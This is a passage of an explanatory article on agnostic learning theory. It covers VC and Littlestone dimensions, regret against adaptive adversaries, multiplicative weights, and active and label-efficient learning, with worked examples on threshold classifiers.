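# Agnostic learning when an adversary chooses the examples: online prediction, active learning, and what independent or pre-committed examples restore

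## The learner, the adversary and the guarantee

Learning theory is the mathematical study of programs that learn to predict from examples. Much of it concerns classification, where the program guesses a label for each example and the theory bounds how often the guess is wrong. Agnostic learning does not assume that any of the program's candidate rules is correct. The program aims to do nearly as well as the best of them.

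Whether a program can manage that depends on where its examples come from. Theorists describe the possibilities as games between a *learner* and an *adversary*. The adversary represents the worst that a source of data might do, even if no one intends harm, so a guarantee against it also covers every milder source.

### Rules, labels and mistakes

An *example*, x, is the thing to classify, such as an image or a blood-test reading. Its *label*, y, is the answer the learner has to predict, which here is always 0 or 1. A *hypothesis*, or rule, assigns a label to every possible example. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules the learner competes against.

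A single class of rules, called *thresholds*, can illustrate all the definitions. Each example is a number x between 0 and 1, and each rule has a cut-off c. The rule labels x as 1 if x is at or above c, and as 0 otherwise. The cut-off can be slightly above 1, so the class includes the rule that always answers 0. A doctor who calls a patient ill whenever a reading reaches some level is using a threshold.

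If some rule in H is right on every example, the problem is *realizable*. For thresholds, this means that some cut-off, perhaps 0.37, agrees with every label. *Agnostic* learning does not assume that such a rule exists. Two patients with the same reading may have different labels, or illness may occur at both ends of the scale but not in the middle, a pattern no threshold can express. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, states the usual formal goal, which is that with high probability the learner's error is at most the error of the best rule in H plus a small ε.

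*Error* here means the probability of a wrong label on a fresh example, so it needs a probability distribution over pairs of examples and labels. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when x is at least 0.5 and with probability 0.1 when it is lower. The threshold at 0.5 then mislabels 10% of examples, and no threshold does better. A threshold at 0.7 mislabels 90% of examples between 0.5 and 0.7 and 10% of the rest, which is 26% overall. Its *excess error*, meaning its error minus the best rule's, is 0.16.

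When an adversary picks examples one at a time there may be no distribution to speak of, and theorists count mistakes instead. The *regret* of a learner over T rounds is

regret = (mistakes the learner made) − (mistakes of the best single rule in H on the same T examples).

Take five examples in the order 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5, with labels 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. No threshold gets all five right, because 0.4 has label 1 and 0.5 has label 0. A cut-off at 0.3 gets only the last one wrong, so a learner that makes three mistakes has a regret of 2. Regret can also be negative, because the learner may switch rules between rounds or predict in a way that matches no rule in H. The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average disadvantage per round shrinks towards zero.

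### How many labellings a class can produce

The *VC dimension*, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a better measure of how hard a class is to learn than the number of rules in it. There are infinitely many thresholds, for example, but they are about as easy to learn as any class. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points with 0s and 1s, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

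Thresholds have d = 1. A single point at 0.5 can get either label, since a cut-off at 0.3 gives it a 1 and a cut-off at 0.8 gives it a 0. But for any two points, such as 0.3 and 0.6, no cut-off gives 1 to the lower and 0 to the higher. Rules that split a plane along a straight line have d = 3.

A small VC dimension severely limits what a class can do on a large set of points. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* makes this exact. It says that a class of VC dimension d produces, on any n points, at most

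C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

different labellings, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Once n is at least d, the sum is no more than (en/d)^d, with e about 2.718. Without any limit on the class there would be 2^n labellings, so the lemma replaces exponential growth by polynomial growth.

How a threshold labels n distinct points depends only on which gap the cut-off falls in. There are n + 1 gaps, counting those below the first point and above the last, so thresholds produce n + 1 labellings. On the points 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, these are 111, 011, 001 and 000, four of the eight possible labellings. The lemma's formula with d = 1 also gives n + 1, so the bound is exact here. On 20 points, thresholds produce 21 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings.

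### What independent examples buy

Suppose now that a fixed distribution produces n labelled examples independently, and the learner must settle on a rule for future examples from the same distribution. The natural method is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM: pick the rule in H with the fewest mistakes on the sample. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) states the classical guarantee in two steps. First, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H has a sample error within

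Δ = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

of its true error, where C is a constant. Second, the rule that ERM picks has excess error of at most 2Δ. The second step takes one line to check. The chosen rule's true error is at most Δ above its sample error, its sample error is no higher than that of the best rule, and the best rule's sample error is at most Δ above its true error.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma lets the first step cover infinitely many rules at once. The number of distinct ways the rules can label a finite set of points grows only polynomially with the size of the set, while the probability that a given labelling's error on the sample is far from its expected value falls exponentially with n. This counting argument leaves an extra logarithmic factor in the bound, which a finer argument removes.

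So excess error is of order √(d/n). Reducing it to ε takes on the order of d/ε² examples, compared with d/ε in the realizable case. For thresholds (d = 1) and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 examples instead of 100, ignoring constants.

The rate between those extremes was settled only recently. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that ERM is slightly wasteful when the best rule is nearly perfect, and Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner that is not. If L* is the error of the best rule, their learner's excess error is of order √(L*·d/n) + d/n, leaving out the terms in δ, and a lower bound of the same form shows that no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor. (The constant in their theorem is 200 million, so this is a statement about growth rates. It is no guide to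 how much data to collect.)

All of this assumes that the sample represents the examples still to come. Suppose a sample of 200 readings has none between 0.4 and 0.6, with label 0 on every lower reading and label 1 on every higher one. Every cut-off inside the gap fits perfectly, and the learner has no way to choose among them. With independent draws this hardly matters. If the distribution put even 5% of its probability in the gap, the chance that all 200 draws would miss it is about 1 in 28,500. So if the sample missed a region, most future examples very probably will too. But an adversary who sees the sample before choosing the next example will choose 0.5. The mathematics above doesn't cover that example, because it bounds an average over the distribution, and the adversary didn't draw the example from that distribution.

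### A dimension for examples that respond to the learner

The VC dimension is defined using a set of points that stays the same whatever labels the points get. An adaptive adversary can choose each point based on the labels so far, so the corresponding measure uses a tree of points instead. Nick Littlestone introduced this measure in the late 1980s.

Let each node of a complete binary tree hold an example and have two branches, one for label 1 and one for label 0. The class H *shatters the tree* if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in H agrees with all the labels along that path. The *Littlestone dimension*, L, is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters, where depth counts the examples on a path. If H shatters arbitrarily deep trees, L is infinite.

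Here is a depth-3 tree for thresholds. Left branches carry label 1 and right branches carry label 0. Each entry in the bottom row is a cut-off that fits the path leading to it.

```
                             1/2
                    1 /               \ 0
             1/4                             3/4
        1 /       \ 0                   1 /       \ 0
     1/8             3/8             5/8             7/8
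  1 /   \ 0       1 /   \ 0       1 /   \ 0       1 /   \ 0
 1/16    3/16    5/16    7/16    9/16    11/16   13/16   15/16
```

For example, if the point 1/2 gets label 0, the cut-off lies above 1/2 and the next example is 3/4. If 3/4 gets label 1, the cut-off is at most 3/4 and the next example is 5/8. If 5/8 gets label 0, a cut-off of 11/16 agrees with all three labels.

The tree can continue past depth 3. After k labels, the possible cut-offs form an interval of width 1/2^k, and an interval of real numbers always has a midpoint to ask about next. Thresholds therefore shatter trees of every depth, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite even though their VC dimension is 1.

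Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension because the cut-off can be any real number. With only 1,024 possible cut-offs, the halving runs out after ten steps, so L = 10. In general d ≤ L ≤ log₂|H|, as Gourdeau shows. The left inequality holds because any shattered set of d points makes a tree of depth d, with the same point at every node of a level. The right one holds because different paths need different rules. An infinite class can still have a small L. For example, the rules that give label 1 to a single number and 0 to all others have L = 1, since one label of 1 leaves only one consistent rule. But Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, call classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived" and give thresholds as their example of an ordinary class without it. An infinite L is a serious problem because L governs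 regret when an adversary picks each example.

(Conventions differ by one. Some papers number the top level of the tree zero, so that their dimension for the same class can be one lower.)

### Four adversaries

In each round of prediction, an example arrives, the learner predicts its label, and then the label is revealed. The games differ in who chooses the example and the label, and when.

| Adversary | Who picks the examples, and when | Who picks the labels, and when | What the learner sees before predicting |
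|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The adversary, one per round, after watching all earlier rounds | The adversary, in the same round | The current example; earlier examples and their labels |
| Oblivious | The adversary, all of them before play starts | The adversary, also before play starts | The current example; earlier examples and their labels |
| IID | Chance, using a distribution that the adversary chooses once | Chance, from the same distribution, together with the example | The current example; earlier examples and their labels |
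| Transductive | The adversary, all of them before play starts | The adversary, round by round, in reply to the learner | The whole list of unlabelled examples; earlier labels |

The learner never sees the distribution used by the IID (independent and identically distributed) adversary, only examples drawn from it. In the version with a sample, the learner receives n labelled examples in one batch and must then predict.

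The strong adversary may know how the learner works, including the probabilities of any random choices, but it must fix each label before the learner makes those choices. Otherwise it could contradict every prediction, and the learner would make T mistakes in T rounds, while the better of the two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1", would make at most T/2. This restriction matters less in the realizable game, where it changes the optimal number of mistakes by at most a factor of two, according to *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025).

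The oblivious adversary is barely weaker than the strong one, even though it cannot react to the learner. Chase and colleagues explain why. Before play starts, the adversary walks down a shattered tree, tossing a fair coin for the label at each node, and writes down the examples and labels along the way. The sequence is then fixed, but the learner still cannot predict any label better than chance, so it errs on half of them on average, while some rule in H fits the whole path. For thresholds, the path can be arbitrarily long.

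A transductive learner sees the list of examples in advance. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) illustrates this with an airport whose managers must decide each day how many passport officers to assign. They know the flight schedule, which serves as the list of examples, well in advance, but they learn whether each day was busy only afterwards.

Blanchard and Kpotufe distinguish two versions of regret. Against an adaptive adversary, they compare the learner with the rule that performs best on the sequence that actually occurred. Against an oblivious adversary, they compare it with the rule that has the fewest expected mistakes, so the learner's luck cannot affect which rule is chosen. The first comparison is stricter, because choosing the rule in hindsight can only improve its performance.

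### Bad labels and badly chosen examples

In the agnostic setting, every adversary in the table may give false labels, so false labels alone do not explain the damage the strong adversary does. The IID adversary may choose a distribution in which the label is a fair coin toss whatever x is. Every threshold then errs half the time. The √(d/n) guarantee still holds, but it is of little use because the best rule is no better than guessing. The transductive adversary can also choose labels in response to the learner's predictions, and finite VC dimension is still enough for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

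Hanneke and colleagues separate uncertainty about the labelling (which rule is best) from uncertainty about the instances (which examples the learner will have to classify). Thresholds are easy to learn when only the labelling is uncertain. Their infinite Littlestone dimension matters when the instances are uncertain too, because the adversary in the tree needs to place each new example exactly where the surviving cut-offs disagree.

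### When labels cost money

So far the learner has received every label for free, but in practice somebody has to produce them. The image collection ImageNet, with about 15 million labelled pictures, took 48,940 paid annotators in 167 countries more than two years to produce (Zhu 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*). In medicine, a single label may require a specialist's time or a laboratory test. Unlabelled examples are usually much cheaper.

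*Active learning* lets the learner choose which examples to have labelled, and counts the labels it requests. It aims to match the error of a *passive* learner, which gets a label for every example, with far fewer labels. Thresholds are the standard illustration. By the count above, they can label 1,023 points in 1,024 ways, and if the problem is realizable, one of these labellings is correct. The label of the middle point rules out half of them, because a 1 puts the cut-off at or below that point and a 0 puts it above. Binary search repeats this on the points still in doubt and finds the correct labelling with ten labels. For an error of ε, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels and binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε).

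The search can skip most labels because they would add no information. Once 0.4 has label 0 and 0.6 has label 1, all the remaining thresholds agree on every example outside the interval between those points. That interval is the *disagreement region*, the set of examples on which the remaining rules differ, and only a label from inside it can eliminate any of them.

Binary search and the Littlestone tree use the same sequence of midpoints. A learner who chooses the midpoints can determine the labels of a thousand points by asking for the labels of just ten. If an adversary chooses them instead and the learner has to predict their labels, the learner can make a mistake at each one.

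Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, used this sort of selection at Google to train language models to recognise adverts that break policy. They looked for pairs of very similar adverts to which the current model gave different labels, and sent those pairs to human experts. Between 250 and 450 expert-labelled examples replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. For the larger of their two models, agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder. The smaller model did about as well as before. The improvement cannot all be attributed to selection, because the experiment changed both which adverts were labelled and who labelled them.

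Binary search is riskier in agnostic problems. If the label of the middle point happens to be misleading, the search discards the half that contains the best cut-off and never returns to it. A careful learner has to request repeated labels in the same neighbourhood, so it saves fewer labels. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* proves that some saving always remains when the examples are independent.

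Often the learner cannot pick examples from a pool. In *selective sampling*, examples arrive in a stream, and the learner decides as each example arrives whether to request its label. It cannot ask for a more useful example, so whoever supplies the stream controls whether one near the cut-off ever appears, and whether it appears before the learner has to predict on others like it.

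## Free labels, but the adversary picks every example

In online prediction, the learner sees every label without having to request it. But a learner that competes with thresholds against the strong adversary can do no better than guess at random, even though thresholds have a VC dimension of only 1.

### The binary-search attack

The adversary keeps track of the cut-offs that agree with every label so far. At the start, these are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Each round has four steps.

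1. The adversary presents the midpoint of the remaining range.
2. It tosses a fair coin to choose the label and hides the result.
3. The learner predicts.
4. The adversary reveals the label. A 1 puts the cut-off at or below the midpoint, so the lower half of the range remains. A 0 leaves the upper half.

If the first four tosses give 0, 1, 1 and 0, the game runs as follows.

| Round | Example | Label | Cut-offs still possible |
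|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | above 0.5, up to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | above 0.5, up to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1 | above 0.5, up to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0 | above 0.5625, up to 0.625 |

A cut-off at 0.6 agrees with all four labels, while the learner gets two of them wrong on average. After 1,000 rounds, the learner has made 500 mistakes on average, and the remaining range of cut-offs is 1/2^1000 wide. Every cut-off in that range agrees with all 1,000 labels, so the expected regret is 500, or T/2 after T rounds.

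The learner gains nothing from knowing this procedure in full, remembering every label or having unlimited computing power, because the next coin toss is independent of everything it knows. A learner that never randomizes does even worse, because the adversary can work out each prediction beforehand and choose the opposite label, causing 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. The range still halves each time and never becomes empty.

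Some threshold fits every label, so the attack works even in a realizable problem. An oblivious adversary can run it too, by tossing all the coins before play starts. *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) writes the resulting sequence as one formula,

x_t = 1/2 + s₁/4 + s₂/8 + … + s_(t−1)/2^t,

where each s is +1 or −1 according to one of the tosses.

### Where the VC argument breaks

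The Sauer–Shelah lemma still holds during the attack, so thresholds can label any 1,000 distinct points in only 1,001 ways, even when the adversary chooses the points. But the attack changes how the points relate to the coin tosses.

If the adversary had to fix all 1,000 points before tossing any coins, each of the 1,001 labellings would have a 1 in 2^1000 chance of matching the tosses. The chance that some threshold fits perfectly would then be about 1 in 10^298. The best threshold would typically make about 475 mistakes, and a learner that guessed throughout would have an expected regret of about 25. In the attack, some threshold always fits perfectly. The class, the coins and the number of labellings are the same in both games, but in the attack each toss determines where the next point goes, and therefore which 1,001 labellings are available.

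The VC argument bounds the chance of a misleading result for each labelling, then adds up those chances over a short list of labellings. This is valid only if the list does not depend on the coin tosses. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) identifies this step as the one that fails when an adversary picks the examples.

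As a result, past examples no longer represent later ones. After 20 rounds of the attack, the learner knows how to label all but about a millionth of the interval from 0 to 1, and the adversary picks every later example from that millionth.

### A guarantee that holds for any sequence

If the class is finite, the learner can avoid this problem by using *multiplicative weights*, a method that keeps a score for every rule and predicts by a weighted vote. The following version, for N rules and T rounds, is from Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz's 2009 paper *Agnostic Online Learning*.

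1. Give every rule a weight of 1, and set the learning rate η = √(8 ln N / T).
2. When an example arrives, add up the weights of the rules that label it 1 and divide by the total weight. Predict 1 with that probability, and 0 otherwise.
3. When the label arrives, multiply the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η).
4. Return to step 2 for the next example.

Suppose the learner has three rules, with cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and, for simplicity, that each mistake halves a rule's weight. The first example is 0.6, which two of the three rules label 1, so the learner predicts 1 with probability 2/3. If the label turns out to be 0, the weights of those two rules drop from 1 to 1/2. If the next example is also 0.6, the learner predicts 1 with probability 1/2. The learner never discards a rule, so one misleading label cannot eliminate the best rule.

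The learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best rule by at most

√(T ln N / 2).

The proof follows the total weight W. Let p be the share of the weight on rules that are wrong in a given round, which is also the learner's probability of a mistake. Step 3 multiplies W by 1 − p + p·e^(−η), and a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). W starts at N, so after T rounds it is at most N·e^(−ηM + Tη²/8), where M is the learner's expected number of mistakes. But W is also at least the weight of the best rule, which is e^(−ηM*) if that rule made M* mistakes. Taking logarithms of both bounds gives

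M − M* ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

The chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal, and they add up to √(T ln N / 2).

This calculation doesn't use the examples' positions or any relation between early and late rounds, so it holds for every sequence of examples and labels, including one that an adversary constructs while looking at the current weights. The adversary only has to choose each label before the learner makes its random choice.

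The bound grows with the square root of ln N, so squaring the number of rules raises it by only about 41%. A smaller bound is possible when some rule is nearly perfect. If the learner knows that the best rule will make at most M* mistakes, it can use a different learning rate that limits its expected number of mistakes to M* + √(2M* ln N) + ln N.

### From counting rules to the Littlestone dimension

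A class can contain many rules and still be easy to learn. The bound above does not apply to the infinite class of rules that each give label 1 to a single number, although that class has a Littlestone dimension L of only 1. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, showed that in realizable problems the best deterministic learner makes exactly L mistakes in the worst case.

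No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than L mistakes, because the adversary can walk down a shattered tree of depth L and contradict every prediction. A learner can guarantee at most L by keeping all the rules that agree with the labels so far. When an example arrives, it splits these rules into those that label it 0 and those that label it 1, and predicts the label given by the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If that prediction is wrong, the remaining rules have a smaller dimension than the full set had before the split. Otherwise both groups would shatter trees of the full depth, and placing those trees under the current example would make a tree one level deeper than the maximum. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least 1. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes that the exact match holds only for deterministic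 learners and realizable problems.

In an agnostic problem, this method could discard the best rule after its first mistake. Ben-David and colleagues found a way to keep using the method. If Littlestone's algorithm were given the best rule's labels instead of the true ones, it would make at most L mistakes. Anyone who knew the rounds of those mistakes could therefore reproduce the best rule's labels exactly by running the algorithm and reversing its prediction in those rounds.

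The learner does not know which rounds these are, so it sets up one *expert* for every possible list of at most L rounds and runs multiplicative weights over the experts. The number of experts is C(T,0) + C(T,1) + … + C(T,L), the Sauer–Shelah formula with L in place of d. This count stays valid however the adversary chooses the examples, because the experts compute their answers as the examples arrive. The regret is at most about √(L·T·ln T / 2).

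Ben-David and colleagues also proved that no learner can guarantee fewer than √(LT/8) mistakes beyond those of the best rule. Their adversary stays at each node it visits in a shattered tree for T/L rounds, labels every round by a coin toss, and then follows the branch that matches the majority. The learner is wrong half the time on average. Some rule agrees with the majority at every node visited, and the majority in k tosses exceeds k/2 by at least √(k/8) on average. Setting k = T/L and adding over the L nodes gives √(LT/8). With 1,024 possible cut-offs (L = 10) and 1,000 rounds, this lower bound is 35 extra mistakes, while multiplicative weights run directly on the cut-offs guarantees at most 59.

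The extra factor of √(ln T) in the upper bound arises because the number of experts grows with T. Twelve years passed before Alon and colleagues removed it by letting experts approximate a rule instead of copying it. They constructed a probability distribution over experts that works for any sequence. For each rule, it gives at least a share of order δ^L to the experts that disagree with the rule on at most a fraction δ of the examples, and this share does not shrink as T grows. By combining approximations at many values of δ, they showed that the optimal regret is of order √(LT).

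They left open whether a finite list of experts could replace their distribution. Shao and Tao (2026), in *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma*, proved that at most (C/δ)^L experts are enough, where C is a constant, and that some classes need that many, up to the value of C. For thresholds on the real line, by contrast, the number of experts must grow exponentially with T at any fixed error below 1/4. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*, extended the √(LT) rate from two labels to any number, even infinitely many. They used a version of the Littlestone tree in which the two branches at a node may carry any two different labels.

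### Sampling against an adaptive opponent

Alon and colleagues reached the optimal regret by studying whether a random sample still represents a population that reacts to the sampling. Their example is a navigation app that estimates congestion from some of its drivers and then reroutes drivers, which changes the traffic it is measuring.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, had turned this question into a game. An adversary sends numbers one at a time, and a sampler keeps each with a fixed probability. The adversary sees which numbers are kept. It always sends the midpoint of its current range, then moves to the upper half if the sampler kept the number and to the lower half if not. Each new number is therefore larger than all the numbers kept so far and smaller than all those rejected. If the sampler keeps 100 numbers out of 1,000, they are the 100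 smallest, and the sample median is near the 50th smallest number instead of the 500th. If the sampler had hidden its choices, the sample median would have been close to the true median.

In this game, a sample represents the stream if, for every rule in H, the share of sampled points that the rule labels 1 is within ε of the share in the whole stream. Alon and colleagues proved that a sample whose size does not depend on the length of the stream can represent it if and only if L is finite. A random sample of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε² represents the stream with probability 1 − δ. For independent examples, the same formula holds with d in place of L.

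Both the sampling error and the regret depend on the *sequential Rademacher complexity*, which measures how large an imbalance the adversary can create between two randomly assigned colours. A coin toss colours each point red or blue, and the adversary sees the colour before placing the next point. It tries to make some rule give label 1 to many more points of one colour than of the other. Against thresholds on the real line, it can put all the red points on one side of a cut-off and all the blue points on the other, so the imbalance after n points is about n/2. If L is finite, the imbalance is at most of order √(Ln), which gives the √(LT) regret.

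### Does finite precision rescue the learner?

The attack needs more precise numbers each round. By round 1,000, the adversary has to write an example with 1,000 binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev raised this objection to their own attack, which they called "theoretical only". Storing even one element of the stream would take memory proportional to the stream's length.

Suppose every cut-off is a 64-bit number. There are then 2^64 thresholds, about 18 billion billion, and L = 64. The binary-search attack ends after 64 rounds, when only one cut-off remains, and a guessing learner makes 32 mistakes on average. If the problem is realizable, the adversary can't force any more mistakes after that. Littlestone used nearly the same example in 1988 to show how much the two dimensions can differ.

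An agnostic adversary can do more harm because it can repeat each midpoint for many rounds and label it by coin toss each time. Multiplicative weights limits the regret to √(T × 64 ln 2 / 2), which is about 149 at T = 1,000 (15% of rounds) and about 4,700 at T = 1,000,000 (less than 0.5%). The lower bound of √(LT/8) is about 2,800 at a million rounds, so no algorithm could do much better.

The objection is therefore correct that thresholds on a real computer are learnable even against the strong adversary, though a guarantee of 149 excess mistakes in 1,000 rounds is weak. The objection is less reassuring for larger classes. A linear rule with 1,000 coefficients of 64 bits each has up to 2^64,000 versions, and the same formula then gives an upper bound of about 149,000 excess mistakes in a million rounds, again 15% of rounds. The true regret may be lower if L is much smaller than the number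 of bits.

Finite precision also doesn't make the VC dimension d a good measure of regret. Thresholds have d = 1 whether their cut-offs have 10 bits, 64 bits or infinitely many, but the adversary can force more regret with each extra bit. No useful bound against the strong adversary can therefore depend on d and T alone, though bounds based on ln|H| or L still hold.

### What the guarantee costs in computation

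The learner can keep track of all 2^64 weights by grouping the cut-offs that lie between the same two neighbouring past examples, since these have made the same predictions and so have the same weight. After t rounds there are at most t + 1 groups to track.

Other classes can be much harder, because Littlestone's algorithm repeatedly computes Littlestone dimensions, which are intractable even to approximate. For some classes with finite L, no computer program can run the algorithm. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) therefore studies learners that can access their class only through an *oracle*, a subroutine that answers questions about it. An ERM oracle returns the rule with the fewest mistakes on a given dataset. The paper's algorithm needs only a weaker oracle, which determines whether any rule in the class fits a given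 dataset perfectly.

The algorithm stores the label sequences that some rule in H could have produced on the examples so far. When a new example arrives, it extends each sequence with a 0 and with a 1, uses the oracle to find which extensions are possible, and deletes the others. It then predicts by a vote of the remaining sequences, each weighted by the number of experts it represents. The Sauer–Shelah lemma applies despite the adaptive adversary because the sequences label only examples that have already arrived. At most on the order of t^d sequences survive at round t, so the total number of oracle calls is of order T^(d+1). Earlier methods needed T raised to a power that grows exponentially with L.

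So the VC dimension bounds the number of calls, although it cannot bound the regret. Even with this improvement, the method is feasible only for simple classes. Over 1,000 rounds, T^(d+1) is a million for d = 1 and 10^33 for d = 10. The regret also grows exponentially with L, which is worse than √(LT). *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025), by the same three authors, had already shown that for some classes, any learner that makes finitely many calls to an ERM oracle must incur regret of order √(T·2^L), so no such learner can avoid the exponential dependence on those classes.

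A learner can make fewer calls if it accepts more regret. Attias and colleagues use the adversarial law of large numbers to show that the learner can run their algorithm on a random subset of the rounds. For example, when d = 1, this can cut the calls from order T² to order T^1.5 while raising the regret from about √T to about T^0.75, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on L.

They also proved a limit on such savings. In their construction the examples fall into hidden blocks, and each rule gives label 1 to exactly one block, so that d = L = 1. The adversary presents new points from two blocks, labelling one block 1 and the other 0. Without asking the oracle, the learner cannot tell which block a new point belongs to and has to guess. After each call the adversary switches to two fresh blocks. A learner that makes at most Q calls has an expected regret of at least

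T/(2(Q + 1)) − Q/2.

With 99 calls in a million rounds, that is about 4,950 excess mistakes. A learner that knew the blocks from the start could keep its regret to the order of √T, which is 1,000. If the number of calls stays fixed as T grows, the regret is proportional to T. The formula stops giving a useful limit once Q reaches about √T, far below the T² calls that the algorithm uses when d = 1. Nobody yet knows how many calls between √T and T² are necessary.

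## Costly labels, and the adversary picks every example

In this game the adversary still chooses every example, but the learner sees only the labels it pays for. Each round has four steps.

1. The adversary chooses an example and its label, and shows the learner the example.
2. The learner predicts the label.
3. The learner decides whether to buy the label.
4. If it buys, it sees the label. Otherwise the label stays hidden, and the learner never finds out whether its prediction was right.

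Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, introduced this game as *label-efficient prediction*. It is selective sampling in which an adversary chooses the stream of examples. The learner tries to keep both its regret and its number of label requests low. Zhu's target is for regret to grow more slowly than T and label requests to grow only like log T. A learner that met this target would match the exponential saving of binary search.

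### Asking only where the rules disagree

In a realizable problem, the obvious strategy is to keep every rule that agrees with the labels seen so far, and to request a new label only when these rules disagree about the current example. When they agree, their prediction must be right, because the correct rule is among them. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) presents this as the CAL algorithm, named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner.

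The strategy saves labels only if the labels it requests eliminate many rules. For example, thresholds can label 1,023 points in 1,024 ways. Binary search finds the right labelling with ten labels, but it has to start with the middle point. An adversary can instead present the points from lowest to highest and label each one 0. At each point, only the lowest surviving cut-off gives the label 1, so the requested label eliminates only that cut-off. The learner therefore requests all 1,023 labels.

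If the cut-off can be any real number, buying labels hardly helps the learner against the binary-search attack. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) considers a learner that can call an expert for the label at a cost of α. Even if it has called the expert in every earlier round, it has exactly a 1/2 chance of guessing the next label correctly. If a mistake costs 1, the expected cost of each round is therefore at least the smaller of α and 1/2, so the expected total grows in proportion to T. At α = 0.1, the expected cost of a thousand rounds is at least 100.

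### Rules that differ at a single point

Thresholds need many labels because of the order in which the examples arrive, but some other classes need many labels in any order. Suppose there are a million possible examples. The class contains a base rule that labels them all 0 and, for each example, a rule that labels only that example 1.

With free labels, the learner errs at most once, because L = 1, as for the similar infinite class described earlier. But suppose labels cost money, the learner must never err, and the base rule is correct. Each 0 the learner buys eliminates only the rule that differs from the base rule at that example, so it cannot rule out a 1 at any example until it buys that label. It therefore has to buy a million labels. Choosing the order itself would not help, because no example splits the surviving rules more evenly than any other.

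Such rules also occur inside ordinary classes. The lecture slides *Active Learning*, based on material by Sanjoy Dasgupta, place the examples on a circle and classify them with straight lines. A line can miss the circle or cut off one short arc. With a thousand arcs, a thousand lines each differ from the base rule on a single arc. The learner needs about a thousand labels to tell them apart, even though lines in the plane have a VC dimension of only 3.

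A learner that is allowed some mistakes may still have to buy many labels, because it sees a mistake only when it buys the label. Helmbold and Panizza describe an adversary that keeps presenting an example on which one surviving rule answers 1 and all the others answer 0. If the learner is certain to buy the label eventually, the adversary makes it 0, which eliminates the one rule that answered 1. Repeating this forces N − 1 purchases for N rules. If there is some chance that the learner never buys the label, the adversary makes it 1, and the expected number of mistakes grows without limit as the game continues.

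When the number of rounds is fixed, the damage can be quantified. Suppose the learner requests at most m labels on average, where m is at most N/3.

1. The adversary picks 3m rules and divides the T rounds into 3m equal blocks.
2. In each block, a different one of these rules answers 1 while all the others answer 0.
3. The adversary chooses one of the 3m rules at random to be correct, and labels every round accordingly.

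The learner has at most a 1/3 chance of requesting a label during the correct rule's block. Otherwise, it follows the majority, answers 0, and is wrong in all T/(3m) rounds of the block. So it makes at least 2T/(9m) mistakes on average. With 100 labels in a million rounds, that is 2,222 mistakes. The bound applies to learners that predict with the majority of surviving rules, which Helmbold and Panizza show is the best policy in this game.

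A simple random strategy comes fairly close. Whenever the surviving rules disagree, the learner requests the label with probability m/T. If the majority was wrong and the learner requested the label, it eliminates at least half of the surviving rules. This can happen at most log₂N times, so the expected number of mistakes is at most (T − m)·log₂N/m. This count excludes wrong guesses in rounds where the learner requests the label, assuming it can wait for the label before acting. For 1,024 rules and the same 100 labels, the limit is about 100,000 mistakes.

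 Helmbold and Panizza's refinement is to buy more often when the vote is close. If the learner will accept M mistakes on average, and the minority holds a share r of the surviving rules, it buys with probability

log₂N / (log₂N + M·log₂(1/r)).

With N = 1,024 and M = 100, this is 9% when the vote is evenly split and 1% when one rule disagrees with the rest.

The lower and upper bounds on average mistakes per round both shrink like 1/m. Reducing the average to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε labels, which is also what a passive learner needs for thresholds when the examples are independent. Choosing which examples to label no longer gives an exponential saving, even though one rule labels every example correctly.

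### A rule that loses the early rounds

In an agnostic problem even the best rule makes mistakes, so one wrong answer is no reason to discard a rule. The following sequence needs only two rules, thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6. Every example is 0.5, which the first rule labels 1 and the second labels 0.

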